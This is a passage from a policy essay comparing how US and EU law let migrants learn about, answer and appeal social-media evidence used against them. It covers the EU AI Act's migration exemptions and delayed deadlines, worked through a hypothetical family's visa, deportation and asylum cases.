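The Act also relaxes its disclosure rules for migration authorities. Most high-risk systems go into a public EU database, but the European Commission's *Article 49* puts migration systems in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Even there, according to Statewatch's *Annex II*, suppliers may leave out some details, including the description of the data a system uses and how it works, which is where they would disclose that a product analyses social media. Authorities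 can also leave out summaries of their assessments of how a system affects people's rights.

When a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. According to the text that Blue Note Logic reproduces, governments can waive this requirement for migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for national security, so a security service that screens applicants' posts may fall outside it.

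Ibsais (2025) argues that these exemptions may worsen discrimination against refugees and asylum seekers. The exemptions will matter more as the EU automates its borders. Statewatch's *Cop out* reports that the agency that runs the EU's migration databases is building tools to profile travellers by algorithm. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a smuggler who knew a system's keywords could tell clients what to delete. But the name of a product and the kinds of data it uses reveal very little, and the United States publishes both for some tools in DHS's AI inventory.

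Most of the migration rules are not yet in force. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for migration systems to 2 December 2027. Systems in use before then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. AI components of the EU's large border databases must comply by the end of 2030 if they are in service before August 2027.

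An asylum office that starts using a social media tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before the high-risk rules apply to it, though the office would have to follow the GDPR throughout. The articles on registration and on explaining decisions probably have little practical effect before December 2027. They are not formally delayed, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the provision that defines those systems is delayed.

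### One photograph in three procedures

Suppose Ahmad and two relatives posted the photograph of the funeral. The State Department has revoked Ahmad's student visa, and ICE is trying to deport him. His sister Lina has applied for a visa at the US embassy in Amman. Their cousin Yusuf, a Syrian, has asked for asylum in the Netherlands. In each case, an analyst has read the word "martyr" as praise for a militant.

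Lina may never find out that the post was used. A consular officer who refuses a visa must normally cite the provision of law the refusal is based on, but Congress removed that requirement for refusals on criminal or security grounds. The officer may instead cite the rule that visitors must show they intend to go home, and he can do so without mentioning the photograph. Lina may suspect her Facebook page or her modest salary, but she can't tell which led to the refusal.

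Ahmad receives a written notice of the charges against him, but it may say only that his visa is no longer valid. He will learn about the photograph if the government submits it as evidence, or if the government's internal memos become public in another lawsuit, as its memos on the campus protesters did.

Yusuf will probably learn about the monitoring when a caseworker asks him about it. Under the GDPR, an authority that collects someone's data from another source generally has to inform them within a month, with exceptions for secrecy and for collection that the law expressly requires or permits. Once the high-risk rules apply, the authority will also have to tell him if a high-risk system helps decide his case, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal. A separate rule covers police use.

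US law makes visa records confidential, so a freedom-of-information request is unlikely to get Lina much beyond the papers she submitted herself. Ahmad has a right to a reasonable opportunity to examine the evidence against him, except for some national-security information. But that right covers only what the government uses in court, so the analyst's notes, the score and the faulty translation may all stay in a file that he has no general right to see.

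Yusuf's lawyer can normally read the information the asylum office bases its decision on. The office may withhold material to protect security or its sources, but the court that hears the appeal must be able to see it.

Lina's interview may last only a few minutes. If the officer asks about the photograph, she can explain what *shahid* means. If he doesn't, she can apply again for another $185, but she will have to guess what needs explaining. She can't rely on USCIS's practice of showing applicants a damaging post, because USCIS doesn't decide her visa.

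Ahmad can testify, call an expert on Arabic and submit printouts of the forty condolences. He has the right to a lawyer, but the government won't pay for one, and it is difficult to find an expert on funeral customs from a detention centre. The government must prove by clear and convincing evidence that he is deportable. But if the only charge is that he has no valid visa, the government may need to prove little more than the revocation, and the immigration judge might never have to decide what the photograph means.

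Yusuf has the best opportunity of the three to respond. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1348* (2024), which has governed EU asylum procedures since 12 June 2026, entitles him to a personal interview with an interpreter, a chance to explain contradictions, and a chance to comment on the interview record. If he still has the account, he can show the caseworker the page and his relatives' comments on it.

Visa applicants may be told little about why they were refused. A US consulate denied a visa to Luis Asencio-Cordero, a Salvadoran married to the American lawyer Sandra Muñoz, and cited only a provision about people who intend to commit unlawful acts. After the couple sued, the government disclosed that the officer believed, based partly on his tattoos, that he belonged to the gang MS-13. He denied any connection with the gang. Had the couple known the reason at the start, they could have presented their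 tattoo expert to the consulate rather than waiting until they were in court.

An immigration judge must explain the decision in Ahmad's case. If the Netherlands rejects Yusuf's claim, it must give him written factual and legal reasons. The AI Act adds a right to have an authority explain a high-risk system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, though other laws may restrict this right. The explanation's usefulness will depend on its detail. If the office writes that software matched a banner to an armed group's flag, Yusuf can point out that the words on the banner are the Muslim declaration of faith, but a statement that his file contained "a security indicator" would give him nothing specific to answer.

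**Appealing.** American courts almost never review a consular officer's refusal, a doctrine known as consular nonreviewability, so Lina has no appeal. If a refusal affects an American's own constitutional rights, a court may review it briefly, but only under the lenient *Mandel* test. In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), the Supreme Court held that citizens have no constitutional right to have a foreign spouse admitted, so even marriage to an American doesn't normally make a refusal reviewable. Congress has also barred courts from reviewing ESTA refusals.

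The doctrine has practical reasons. Consulates handle millions of applications, officers may rely on foreign intelligence, and Congress and the president control who may enter. But the EU manages with much less secrecy. When a Schengen country refuses a short-stay visa, the applicant gets a standard form giving the reason and can appeal in that country. In 2020 the Court of Justice added that if the refusal is based on another country's objection, the applicant must be told which country objected and on what specific ground. Appealing from abroad is slow and awkward, and many people probably just apply again, but officers have more reason to check the translation if they know a judge may read the file.

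Ahmad can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals and then to a federal appeals court. The immigration judge and the board belong to the Justice Department, so the appeals court is the first independent court he reaches. It can decide legal and constitutional questions but has little power over discretionary decisions. He can generally challenge his visa revocation in court only as part of the deportation case, and only if the revocation is the sole ground for deporting him.

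Yusuf can take his case to a court that must examine both the facts and the law as they stand when it decides, but the short time limit weakens this right. He has between two weeks and a month to appeal in an ordinary case, but only five to ten days if the office rejects his claim after treating him as a security risk, and he may then have to ask for permission to stay while he appeals. In that time his lawyer has to identify the post, find another translator and perhaps work out what a piece of software did. In a 2022 ruling on the screening of air passengers' records, the Court of Justice rejected self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, partly because people might be unable to challenge a result that nobody can explain.

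### Proposed safeguards and the objections to them

The EDPS wanted legislators to authorise monitoring openly before an agency began it. This would force a public debate and give courts a law to apply. But legislators may authorise a great deal, as they arguably did when they added social media analysis to the services that Frontex and national border authorities share. Such a law helps only if it also limits what officials may collect and for what purpose.

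Another proposal, which USCIS rejected, would require officers to have reasonable suspicion before they search someone's accounts. The agency can argue that screening exists to find people whom nobody suspects yet. That argument is serious at the border but weaker for someone who has lived in the country for ten years, because officials have had other chances to notice a problem. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center told CALO News that the current criteria are "an invitation for an enormous exercise of discretion". A milder rule would require officers to write down what they want to check, such as a job or a marriage, before they look at an account. A supervisor could then at least compare the search with this record.

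Showing people a post before using it against them would probably prevent more mistakes than any other measure here. Agencies object that this takes time and could warn a suspect. The delay would be smaller than it seems, because officers would need to do this only when a post counts against someone, and applicants usually know what their own posts say. An exception for active investigations would avoid warning suspects. Applicants would also immediately notice if an account had been wrongly matched to them. They might still lie about what a post meant, but officers face that problem with every other kind of evidence.

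Critics want agencies to delete what they collect, and the unions in the New York case have asked the court to order it. Officials reply that an old post may expose a false story years later. Deletion can also hurt the person monitored if it destroys proof that an analyst misread something. One answer is to delete material within months if it led to nothing, and to keep material that affected a decision until the deadline for appeals has passed.

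One objection to outside audits and a public register of migration software is that people would learn how to avoid detection. To prevent this, auditors with security clearance could see the details while the public sees only each tool's name, purpose and error rates. Keeping auditors independent is harder, because they may not want to disappoint an agency that chooses and pays them.

Some opponents want to stop automated monitoring altogether. Simon Hankinson of the Heritage Foundation told CALO News that AI had helped to spot a fraudulent pattern involving one person who had sponsored 500 other visa applications. A complete ban might prevent such discoveries, even though they needn't involve reading anyone's opinions. Officers could also still search Facebook by hand. A narrower ban on scoring people's political or religious views would allow fraud checks, but someone would have to inspect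 the software to make sure that a "risk" score wasn't measuring those views under another name.
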